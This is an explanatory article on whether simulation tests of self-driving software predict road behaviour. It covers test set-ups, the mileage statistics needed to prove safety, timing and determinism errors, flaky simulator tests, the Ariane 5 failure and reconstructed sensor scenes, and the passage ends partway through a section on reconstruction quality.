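# Can a driving simulator be trusted to predict real behaviour when the same software drives both the virtual and the real vehicle?

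## How one program comes to drive both a simulated and a real vehicle

In simulation testing of self-driving vehicles, developers connect the software that drives a real car or truck to a computer model of roads and traffic, and observe how it drives. The driving software is the complete program that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. The simulator is a second program that replaces everything else: the road, the weather, the sensors, the physics of the vehicle and the other people on the road. Developers treat the software's behaviour in simulation as evidence of its behaviour in the real vehicle. Besides shared software, this inference requires the same timing, a simulated world that reacts as the real one would, a choice of situations that includes those that matter, and an accurate record of the test.

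### One turn of the loop

A self-driving vehicle repeats a short cycle many times a second. For example, a truck might be following a car along a highway at 30 metres per second, with each cycle lasting a tenth of a second. The truck's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) deliver new readings. The perception stage of the software detects a car 50 metres ahead with its brake lights on, while the localization stage works out where the truck is. The prediction stage estimates where the car will be over the next few seconds. The planning stage compares possible courses, such as braking in lane or moving left, and picks one. The control stage converts that choice into a brake pressure and a steering angle, and the brakes begin to grip. The truck has meanwhile travelled three metres, and the driver behind it may have lifted her foot from the accelerator,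 so the sensors read the scene again.

The software's actions partly determine what it senses next, which engineers call a closed loop. If a braking command comes late, the gap is shorter in the next cycle, so the software has to brake harder, and that changes what the driver behind does. Over a few seconds a small error can grow or die away, and a single cycle is too short to show which will happen.

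The stages need not be separate programs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes modular designs, which keep the stages apart, from end-to-end designs, in which a learned model maps observations to driving decisions or commands. Commercial systems may fall in between. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, describes the system in its robotaxis as a few large models plus an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and that layer is also part of the driving software.

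### The simulator at both ends

The driving software has an input for sensor data and an output for commands to the steering, brakes and engine. To run the software in a virtual world, a developer connects the simulator to both. The simulator then supplies synthetic readings in place of the camera and lidar data, and the commands go to a mathematical model of the vehicle.

Waabi (2022), a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, describes the resulting cycle in *How Waabi World works*. The simulator holds a description of the current scene, including the position and movement of everything in it, and uses it to compute what the truck's sensors would register. The driving software processes those readings and chooses a manoeuvre. The simulator moves the virtual truck accordingly, works out how the other road users respond, updates the scene and computes the next set of readings. In the highway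 example, the simulator would draw the car's brake lights into the camera image, and the braking command would go into equations for the truck's mass and tyres instead of to a brake valve.

The simulator has to model much of the vehicle as well as the scenery. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the driving model that controls Waabi's real trucks also controls the virtual one. It receives simulated video, radar and lidar, while the simulator reproduces the truck's momentum, acceleration and gear shifts, as well as the onboard computer's delays between receiving sensor inputs and processing them. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, says Waabi models these delays for safety reasons. At 30 metres per second, a truck travels three metres further if its brakes engage a tenth of a second later.

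The simulated scene may come from artists' models, reconstructions of recorded drives, or a world model, which is trained to generate the next sensor data from past data and the vehicle's actions.

### What is real in each kind of test

Every test in the table below runs the actual driving software, but the tests differ in how much of the real vehicle and its surroundings they replace.

| Kind of test | Computer | Vehicle | Sensor data | Other road users |
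|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | any | none, or a simulated one | recorded, or computed from recorded traffic | real, but recorded |
| Software-in-the-loop | ordinary computers | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | the vehicle's own | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | the vehicle's own | real | partly or wholly simulated | simulated |
| Mixed-reality testing | the vehicle's own | real, on a real track | live, with virtual road users added | mostly simulated |
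| Road test | the vehicle's own | real | live | real |

Log replay, the oldest and cheapest of these, comes in two forms. In the first, an engineer feeds stored camera and lidar data to a new release of the software, for instance to check whether it detects a cyclist that the previous release missed. This test is open-loop, so if the new release brakes, the next stored image still shows the view from a car that did not. In the second, the engineer places a simulated vehicle among recorded traffic. The simulated vehicle can move differently from the original one, but the other road users still follow their recorded paths. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but is "completely indifferent to your actions", and considers it insufficient for that reason.

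Software-in-the-loop testing closes the loop with nothing real except the software, so a developer can run thousands of copies at once on rented computers. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the computer that will ride in the vehicle, and with it any overload or delay peculiar to that machine. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing adds real brakes, tyres and steering. (Engineers also speak of model-in-the-loop testing, in which a mathematical model replaces the driving software as well; it gives no direct evidence about the program that will go on the road.)

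*The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how Waabi does mixed-reality testing, the newest variant. A real truck drives itself along a closed track while a version of the simulator, running on the truck's computer, adds simulated vehicles or pedestrians to the live camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds. The driving software brakes or swerves for them, and the real truck, which weighs up to 80,000 pounds, responds. Waabi can stage a head-on approach by a drunk driver, which no track operator would attempt with people. Urtasun also says that in ordinary track tests, crews need hours to set up a construction zone, props are limited, and nobody can repeat a hand-coordinated scene exactly enough to compare one software release with the next. This is a company's description of its own product, but those drawbacks come from using physical props, regardless of how well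 Waabi's alternative works.

Lambertenghi and colleagues do not assume that each lower row of the table provides better evidence. They split a test set-up into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer with its driving software. The usual labels do not specify which parts are real, so two laboratories can both report a vehicle-in-the-loop test but mean different set-ups. More real hardware helps only if it is relevant to the claim being tested. A real truck on a real track gives good evidence about stopping distance, but rather little about whether the software would recognise a real pedestrian at dusk if the test used only a synthetic one.

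### Why developers simulate

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, and this makes them very hard to measure by driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how hard. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of a mile without one. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. If the true death rate were F or worse, a record that clean would come up with a probability of at most Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, the developer needs enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%. For a general confidence level C the requirement is

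n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

When C is 0.95, the numerator is −2.996, and for a very small F the denominator is almost exactly −F. The required distance is therefore about 3 divided by the death rate. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the required distance is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

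The benchmark has changed only a little since. The proof takes longer as human drivers become safer. Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* reports that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the required distance at 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

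These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement at the 2013 rate to about 435 million miles, by Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect vehicles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, over roughly 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, takes about 11 billion miles. If the fleet is only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion. Injuries and crashes happen much more often than deaths, so testing for them takes far less driving. At the human rates of 2013, 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash would be enough.

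When the report came out, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles in six years, and Kalra and Paddock said the task was impossible for any developer that wanted the answer before release. Waymo, which grew out of that fleet, has since come close to RAND's 275 million miles with no human at the wheel. The company reported a total of nearly 200 million in February 2026, and said in September that it had passed 270 million by the end of June. The French technology site Clubic gives the figure as 271.3 million in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By Waymo's own analysis, that is enough to support strong statements about common events, such as that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. Clubic notes that it is not yet enough to isolate fatal crashes.

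Waymo's miles also come from more than one version of its software. The R in the formula applies to a fixed piece of software, but Waymo describes a continuous cycle of retraining and revision. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a software change can require renewed evidence. Waymo added some 50 million miles in the three months to the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single release would need more than sixteen months on the road, unaltered and without one death, to reach 275 million. A developer can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence carries over because the new release behaves like the old one wherever it matters. But someone then has to check this, and the practical way is to run both releases through the same large set of situations, which can't be done on public roads because the same situation never occurs twice.

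Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road driving, but warn that uncertainty will remain. Besides reducing the miles driven on roads, simulation lets a developer produce a rare event on demand, without hurting anyone if the software fails. Urtasun makes this point about trucks in particular, which may drive hundreds of miles of straight highway without encountering anything dangerous. Developers can also replay a real drive with one decision changed. Waymo gives the example of checking whether a car that yielded could have safely gone ahead. Waabi uses simulation to test sensor layouts that nobody has built yet.

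Waymo cited billions of simulated miles in February 2026 and tens of billions in August, without clearly stating the period covered. Putting 20 billion simulated miles into the RAND formula would not give a death rate for the road, because R would be the chance of getting through a mile in the simulator. A simulated mile is also not an average mile, since the developer may have chosen it because it contains a hazard. By themselves, the totals show how much testing a company does, but not how well the results transfer to the road.

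### The reality gap

The reality gap, also called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. It can arise anywhere in the loop, such as in the camera images, other drivers' behaviour, the tyres or the timing. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulated view and mark four visible differences, including in the road markings and another road user's appearance. Not every difference matters, and finding out whether any of these four changes the software's behaviour or its test result requires a separate investigation.

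The gap between simulation and reality can change a test result in two ways. The first is false confidence, where the simulator passes software that fails in reality. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road, and an obstacle is 40 metres ahead when the brakes take hold. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the product of tyre grip and gravity. If the simulator wrongly uses a dry-road grip of 0.7, the virtual car stops in 29 metres. With a wet-road grip of 0.4, the real car needs 51 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the driving software may have issued the same commands both times.

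A false alarm is the opposite error, a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. Replayed traffic produces it easily. For example, the new release of the software may slow a little earlier for a junction than the car in the original recording did. A human driver behind it would slow too, but the recorded car follows its old path and runs into the back of the virtual vehicle, so the test reports a collision.

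False alarms waste engineers' time on simulator defects, but engineers discover the error when they investigate the crash the simulator reported. False confidence is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass, so the first sign of the error may be a crash on the road.

How much of either error a developer can tolerate depends on what the simulator is for. Its three main uses are catching regressions (faults introduced by a software change), finding weaknesses and supporting a safety claim, and each demands more of the simulator than the one before. To catch a regression, the developer compares two releases in the same virtual world, so an error that affects both equally may do little harm. When Waabi generates scenarios to make its software fail, enough of the failures need to be real to justify the time engineers spend studying them, but a weakness that the simulator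 misses leaves the company no worse informed than before. A safety claim relies on the tests that the software passes, so every undetected case of false confidence weakens it. Urtasun called simulation "a very important part of the evidence" for taking the human out of Waabi's trucks, though not the only part. Waymo has driven far more virtual miles than real ones, but it still holds that nothing substitutes for driving without a human in the car, because full autonomy brings up situations that simulation may "unconsciously smooth over".

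## What sharing the code guarantees, and what it does not

In an interview with Tech Brew, Raquel Urtasun described what a developer who relies on simulation has to show. A truck that meets exactly the same situation on the road and in the simulator, with the same software in control, should perform the same manoeuvre and follow the same trajectory. So the situation has to match as well as the software. Written out in full, the inference from a simulated drive to a real one has five premises:

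1. Same program: the program in the test is the program in the vehicle, including its settings and learned parts.
2. Same execution: it runs with the same timing in both places.
3. Same response: the simulated world answers its commands with the sensor readings that the real world would return.
4. Relevant situations: the tests include the situations that matter on the road.
5. True record: the test record reports what actually happened in the simulator.

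If all five hold, the developer can conclude that the vehicle will drive on the road as the record shows.

### Behaviour belongs to the program and the world together

Take a single test, and leave timing aside for the moment. Let π stand for the program, which turns the sensor readings received so far into a command, and W for the world, which turns the commands issued so far into the next reading. With o for readings and a for commands, each cycle consists of two steps:

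aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = W(a₁, …, aₜ)

Suppose the real and simulated drives begin with the same sensor reading. The shared program then issues the same first command in both. If the real and simulated worlds respond to that command in the same way, the second reading and the second command also match, and so on to the end of the drive. If the worlds respond differently, the two copies of the program receive different inputs from the second reading on, and they may issue different commands even though neither copy is at fault. Whether the vehicle stops in time for a pedestrian therefore depends on both the program and the world, and sharing the code guarantees only that the program is the same.

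The proof requires exact equality, which no simulator provides. In practice, developers need small differences to stay small. Suppose the software runs ten cycles a second and each cycle multiplies the difference between the two drives by a constant factor. Over five seconds, a one-centimetre difference shrinks to about 0.05 millimetres if the factor is 0.9, but grows to 1.17 metres if it is 1.1. Ordinary lane keeping tends to shrink differences, because the software steers back towards the middle of the lane. Choosing whether to merge ahead of another car or behind it can magnify them, because a few centimetres may change which option the planner picks.

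A conclusion that needs all five premises is no better supported than the weakest of them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) applies this as a rule to many kinds of test environment, where the weakest necessary type of evidence limits any claim about deployment. Narrower claims can need fewer premises. For example, if the program divides by zero during a simulated drive, an engineer can confirm the fault by reading the code, even if the simulated road was crude.

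### What shared code removes

Without shared code, the developer has to write a second, simpler controller for the simulator and keep the two programs in agreement. If an engineer shortened the following gap from 2 seconds to 1.5 in the vehicle's software but forgot the simulator's copy, every later simulated drive would test a more cautious vehicle than the one on the road. A simplified controller also lacks the full program's faults, such as numeric overflows or conflicting rules. Connecting the real software to the simulator removes these discrepancies and lets engineers look for faults in the same code they will have to repair.

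Research robots provide an early example of this practice. Brian Gerkey, Richard Vaughan and Andrew Howard presented Player/Stage at a robotics conference in Coimbra in June 2003, according to the Player Project's *The Stage Robot Simulator*. Player is a server that gives access to a robot's sensors and motors through standard interfaces. The user's controller connects to Player as a client and might, for example, read laser distances and send back a speed and a turning rate. Stage supplies simulated sensors and motors through the same interfaces. According to the project, controllers need few or no changes to move between simulation and hardware, and many designed in Stage have worked on real robots.

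Those successes did not depend on a detailed simulation. Stage represents the world as a two-dimensional bitmap, and Player/Stage explains that its developers chose simple models of many devices, which need little computation, over a faithful model of any one. A slow robot that follows a corridor with a laser needs little from its simulator except the distances to the walls. On a ramp or a wet floor, the same controller would meet conditions that the bitmap does not contain, and the shared interface would not reveal the omission.

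### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. That software moved between two real vehicles rather than from a simulator to a vehicle, but in both cases the same program runs in two different settings.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure its orientation and movement, each with its own computer. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the systems' software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had let Ariane 4 crews quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this function, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into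 an integer. That number could not exceed the integer's limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

About 37 seconds after the engine-ignition command, the conversion failed in the backup unit, and its computer shut down as its specification required. The active unit failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second later. Duplicate hardware gave no protection because both units ran the same code on nearly the same inputs. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

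Engineers had examined conversions of this kind during development. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin made an overflow impossible. For horizontal velocity, that reasoning depended on an assumption about the trajectory, and nobody could have seen from the code alone that the assumption had become false.

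The project had also run many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight. These used much of the real equipment, but specially written software modules replaced the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated signals, but dropped the idea in 1992. Separate tests of the units did not use the Ariane 5 trajectory. In terms of the five premises, the simulations lacked part of the program and the unit tests the relevant situation.

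After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the inertial units' software in a simulated environment with the trajectory from the flight. The Inquiry Board recommended complete closed-loop tests with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as technically feasible. It preferred losing some accuracy in such a test to leaving the inertial units out.

### Whether it really is the same program

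Premise 1 can fail even when both copies come from one code repository, because the program that drives the vehicle depends on the source code and also on how engineers build it, which settings they load and which learned weights they install.

A compiler can translate the same source code into instructions that do arithmetic in different orders, and because computers round their results, the order can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that compiler settings, aggressive optimisation and a move from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor can each change the order. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they can change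 whether a detector reports a pedestrian if its confidence score is close to the threshold.

Weights and configuration can make larger differences. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the same source code can drive differently with different weights. Configuration files may hold the position of each camera, the maximum braking rate or a setting that turns a feature off. Engineers can check most of this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of files) of the executable, the weights and the configuration on both machines.

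Matching hashes do not show which parts of the program ran. A simulator may also need an adapter, extra code that translates its data into the form the driving software expects. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) reports that a driving system written for one simulator could not run in another without substantial adaptation, because the sensor models, data formats and interfaces differed. The adapter is not used on the road, so an error in it affects only the simulator tests.

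Skipping perception is the biggest departure from premise 1. Rendering realistic camera images and lidar returns takes a lot of computing, so many simulators give the planner a list of objects with their exact positions and speeds. For *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) deployed the same version of a driving system on a test track and in Volvo Cars' simulator. In the simulator, ideal sensor models reported the surrounding objects directly, allowing only for the sensors' field of view and for objects hidden behind others. An emulation of the car's sensor-fusion module, which merges the reports of several sensors, turned their output into a list of tracked objects for the planning and control modules.

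Fei and his co-authors state these simplifications and present the simulator as a tool for evaluating decisions, planning and control. It can support claims about those modules, but it could not have predicted how far away the car would detect a stationary vehicle, because they set the ideal sensor's maximum range to match what the car had achieved on the track.

A simulator that gives the planner a perfect object list can miss a serious collision, even when the planner works correctly both in simulation and on the road. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and so needs 33 metres to stop. In the simulator, the list includes a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, and the car stops before reaching her. If the real cameras confirm the pedestrian so late that braking starts only 30 metres away from her, the car hits her at 6.3 metres per second.

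Skipping modules is useful for debugging. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages that modules exchange during tests of a whole driving system and uses them to reconstruct the planner's inputs. Tests of the planner alone then reproduced the same 658 collision failures deterministically and cut reproduction time by 44% to 78%. Unlike a perfect object list, recorded messages preserve any mistake that an earlier module made. But using them is still a form of log replay, with its usual limits once an engineer changes the planner.

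### Clocks, messages and processors

Even an exact copy of the program can behave differently in a simulator if time passes differently there. Many simulators advance the virtual world in fixed steps of, for example, a twentieth of a second. In synchronous mode, the simulator computes one step, sends the sensor readings and pauses the virtual world until the software returns a command. If the software takes 200 milliseconds to do so, the virtual vehicle does not move during the delay, whereas a real vehicle at 30 metres per second travels six metres.

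Engineers have a good reason to use synchronous mode, since without it the result can depend on the speed of the machine. Osikowicz and his co-authors give the example of one computer that needs ten seconds to simulate a second of driving and another that needs two. A program that reads the computer's own clock instead of the simulated one will behave differently on each. For instance, a rule that discards lidar readings more than 100 milliseconds old could discard nearly all of them on the slower machine, and the simulator would report a failure that the real vehicle might never have.

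Timing also affects which information the software uses. In many vehicles, perception, prediction and planning run as separate processes that exchange messages. The planner may start at fixed intervals with the latest object list available. If perception finishes a few milliseconds late, the planner works from the previous list, which is one cycle out of date. A simulator that always runs the stages in order never produces this case. Moving the software to another computer can also prevent such delays, because a rented server may have a faster graphics processor, better cooling and fewer other tasks than the vehicle's computer.

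A worked example shows how much a delay can matter. A simulated car travels at 30 metres per second, and its brakes take hold 78 metres before a stationary obstacle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres, so it stops 3 metres short and passes the test. The real car runs the same program and brakes equally hard, but its computer, network and brakes add 150 milliseconds that the simulator left out. In that time it travels another 4.5 metres, which leaves 73.5 metres for braking. Its speed at the obstacle is

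√(30² − 2 × 6 × 73.5) = √18 ≈ 4.2 metres per second,

or about 15 kilometres per hour. More generally, if the simulated car stops with a margin m, travels at speed v and brakes at rate b, an unmodelled delay d leads to an impact at √(2b(vd − m)) whenever vd is larger than m. Here the three-metre margin absorbs a delay of up to 100 milliseconds. At 110 milliseconds the car already hits the obstacle at 1.9 metres per second.

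Developers can address this by measuring the delays in the vehicle and reproducing them in the simulator, as Waabi says it does. Adding the average delay may not be enough. If the delay is usually 50 milliseconds but occasionally 150, a simulation with a constant 50-millisecond delay passes this test every time. The developer needs to reproduce the whole spread of delays, measured while the vehicle's computer is under load.

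Hardware-in-the-loop tests can provide such measurements because they include the vehicle's own computer. Singh and colleagues say that rigs connecting production software or hardware to a simulated environment provide evidence about real code, devices, drivers and timing. They say that claims about behaviour in the field need further evidence that the environment is representative and that the results transfer.

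### When the same test gives different results

A simulation is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always produce the same output. Some simulators include randomness on purpose, for example to vary how other drivers behave. An engineer can control this by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A repeated test should then in theory give an identical result, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the things that can prevent this in practice. Concurrency means several calculations run at once, so they may finish in a different order each time. Engineers call a simulated test flaky if its result changes between repetitions with identical settings.

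Chance and colleagues measured this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Game developers care more about smooth graphics than exact repetition. The researchers staged six encounters at a T-junction involving cars, pedestrians or both, and ran each one 1,000 times. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints and no driving software took part, so any variation had to come from the simulator, its scripts or the computer. The researchers logged every position each tenth of a second, calculated its standard deviation across the repetitions, and kept the largest value. They set a tolerance of one centimetre, fine enough to tell a collision from a near miss.

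The two encounters that involved only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly. With cars, the worst standard deviation was 3 centimetres when two cars passed each other safely, 31 when they collided, and 59 when a car struck a pedestrian. About five seconds after the pedestrian was struck, a second, uninvolved car also began to deviate. Variation grew with processor load. When the researchers discarded everything after a collision and every run above 75% load, the worst deviation fell to 0.98 centimetres. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under load but did not remove it.

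Rare deviations are easy to miss. In preliminary trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly, and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, an engineer who repeated the test 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation. Chance et al. therefore report the worst variation rather than the average.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measures how often variation between runs changes a test's verdict. The researchers used two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, in five combinations with driving software and test generators. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination (100 for the slowest) and ran every test ten times. Four of the combinations had four measures: lane violations, distance to other vehicles, distance to fixed objects, and whether the car reached its destination.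 A test is soft flaky if a measured value varies, and hard flaky if the verdict switches between pass and fail. The table gives the share of hard flaky tests, as a range across the measures.

| Driving software | Simulator | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in driver | CARLA | 4–16% |
| Pylot, a modular system | CARLA | 0–6% |
| TransFuser, an end-to-end system | CARLA | 0–40% |
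| Built-in driver | BeamNG | 22–74% |
| Built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | BeamNG | 1% |

In one example, two runs start from the same scene, but the car avoids a bicycle ahead of it in one and hits it in the other. Two of the researchers watched the videos for 40 flaky tests from CARLA and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. Most of the others showed either unstable control of the car or ordinary driving that differed a little from run to run. Some of those runs may reveal real weaknesses rather than simulator glitches. With Pylot, running each test ten times exposed 66 tests that violated the distance requirement for other vehicles, while running each test once exposed 19. The extra runs could expose more violations only because the simulation was not deterministic.

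The experiment shows that flakiness is common, but not whether it starts in the simulator or in the driving software, which can also vary between runs. The verdict on lane violations changed in 40% of the tests with TransFuser and about 1% with Pylot, although both drove in CARLA with comparable tests. To find the source, Osikowicz and colleagues compared repeated runs step by step and noted whether the first difference appeared in the simulator's sensor readings or in the software's commands. They ran TransFuser++, a successor of TransFuser, in a newer version of CARLA on 220 benchmark scenarios. No scenario repeated exactly, and in 217 of them the first difference appeared in one of the first three sensor readings, which suggests that it came from the way the simulator sets up a scenario.

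They then ran each scenario ten times and counted violations of the safety requirements. The counts differed between runs in 96 of the 220 scenarios, or 43.6%. Treating any difference in counts as flakiness is broader than requiring a change from pass to fail, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. The remaining 124 scenarios gave the same counts every time even though their sensor readings differed, so small variations are often harmless. In one of the flakiest scenarios, another car sometimes accelerated and cut in ahead of the test vehicle, causing a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. The researchers mention a known fault in this version of CARLA's collision detector, so some of the differences in collision counts may come from recording errors rather than from the driving.

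MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave different counts in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, which shows that near-perfect repetition is possible, at least in simple traffic. It ran with different driving software and scenarios, so the experiment cannot be used to rank the two simulators.

### Why repeatable results can still be wrong

Non-determinism gets in the way of measuring the reality gap. Suppose a real car stops 40 centimetres further along the road than the simulated car did. If the simulated stopping point varies by 59 centimetres from run to run, the difference may be chance. For n simulated runs with standard deviation s and k real runs with standard deviation r, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is

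√(s²/n + r²/k).

With s at 59 centimetres, r at 20 and one run of each, this is 62 centimetres, which is more than the difference the engineer wants to explain. With 100 simulated runs and five real ones, it falls to 11 centimetres, and a 40-centimetre difference becomes hard to attribute to chance. Further simulated runs then help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the five real runs. Averages can also mislead when a test has two distinct outcomes. If the car avoids the bicycle in half the runs and hits it in the other half, an average distance describes neither outcome, so the engineer should compare how often each occurs.

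A repeatable simulator makes the gap between simulated and real behaviour easier to measure but does not reduce it. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, how closely repeated results agree with one another, from accuracy, how closely they agree with the real value. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise treat non-determinism as a complication in measuring the reality gap, not as the gap itself. A fully deterministic simulator that uses dry-road grip on a wet road will give the same wrong stopping distance on every run.

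Comparing two simulators is a stronger check, but it has a similar limit. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that results can differ between simulators and between runs, and describes an approach for trusting tests more when two simulators agree on them. Agreement makes an error peculiar to one simulator less likely, but doesn't protect against an error common to both, such as the wrong tyre grip.

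## Whether the simulated world answers as the real one would

Premise 3 concerns W, the function that turns the software's commands into its next sensor reading. A conventional simulator computes W in three stages, with separate models for the vehicle, the traffic and the sensors. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attempts to close the reality gap, lists differences between the virtual and real worlds in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users. All of these errors reach the software through its sensor readings, so an engineer who sees only that the software braked late cannot tell which stage was wrong.

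### Sensor readings from hand-built scenes

The oldest way to produce camera images is computer graphics. Artists build 3D models of streets, vehicles and trees, and a game engine draws them from the virtual camera's viewpoint. For each pixel, the engine finds the nearest surface in that pixel's direction and computes its colour from the material, the lights and the shadows. For lidar, the simulator follows each laser pulse until it meets a surface, then reports the distance. CARLA works this way.

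The scene is a complete 3D model, so the virtual car can drive anywhere in it and the engineer knows the exact position of every object. But *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Waabi and the University of Toronto, argues that hand-built scenes take too much labour to cover every area a developer wants to test, contain too few kinds of road, vehicle and vegetation, and produce unrealistic sensor data. *ViSE* (2025) makes much the same criticisms, though both papers present alternatives to game engines.

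Sensor physics is another source of error. A real laser pulse widens as it travels, so part of it may hit the edge of a car and the rest the wall behind. Dark paint absorbs much of the light, and a wet road reflects much of it away from the sensor. A simulator that models each pulse as an infinitely thin ray that always returns an echo would show a black car in the rain as a full outline of points, where the real sensor might return only a sparse scatter. The software then detects the car earlier in simulation than on the road, which can give developers false confidence. They can model beam width, reflectivity and noise, but they need realistic values for every surface in the scene. Unrealistic images can also cause failures that would not happen on the road, such as when a detector trained on real photographs overlooks a virtual pedestrian whose clothes look like plastic.

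### Scenes reconstructed from a recorded drive

Newer simulators build the scene from recordings instead. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the renderer samples points along the ray that runs from the camera through that pixel. If the i-th point has opacity αᵢ, its colour counts with the weight

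wᵢ = αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁),

which is its own opacity times the share of light that the nearer points let through. With opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.16, so the second point determines most of the colour. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded photographs. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of soft, semi-transparent coloured ellipsoids and blends them by the same rule.

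Waabi's UniSim builds a simulated scene from a single recorded drive with a camera and lidar. It models the static background and each moving vehicle separately, so an engineer can move, remove or insert a vehicle. The renderer samples points from these models along each ray and combines them in a weighted sum, which another network turns into a full-resolution image. It simulates lidar with the same weighting, reporting the weighted average of the distances to the sampled points. UniSim fills in the sides of a vehicle missing from the recording by using what it has learned from other vehicles and assuming that a car's left and right sides match.

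Yang and colleagues tested the UniSim simulator on eight-second recordings from San Francisco. They took an object detector trained on real images and ran it on simulated ones. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects in the right places, was 40.9 on the real images and 40.2 on simulated images of the same drives. The score fell to 37.0 when the researchers shifted the simulated car two metres sideways. They had no real images from the shifted position for comparison, so part of that fall may come from objects being harder to see from there.

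The figures 40.9 and 40.2 are averages, so their closeness can hide differences between individual images. If the detector misses one pedestrian in the real images and a different one in the simulated images, the averages can still match, but the two drives may differ. In a separate comparison on the original drives, Yang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.82 between the detections on real and simulated images, where 1 is complete agreement. They leave changes of lighting and weather, and jointed figures such as walking people, to future work.

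### Why reconstruction weakens away from the recorded path

UniSim's image quality declines the further the virtual car moves sideways. Yang and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The score was 74.7 at a shift of two metres and 97.5 at three.

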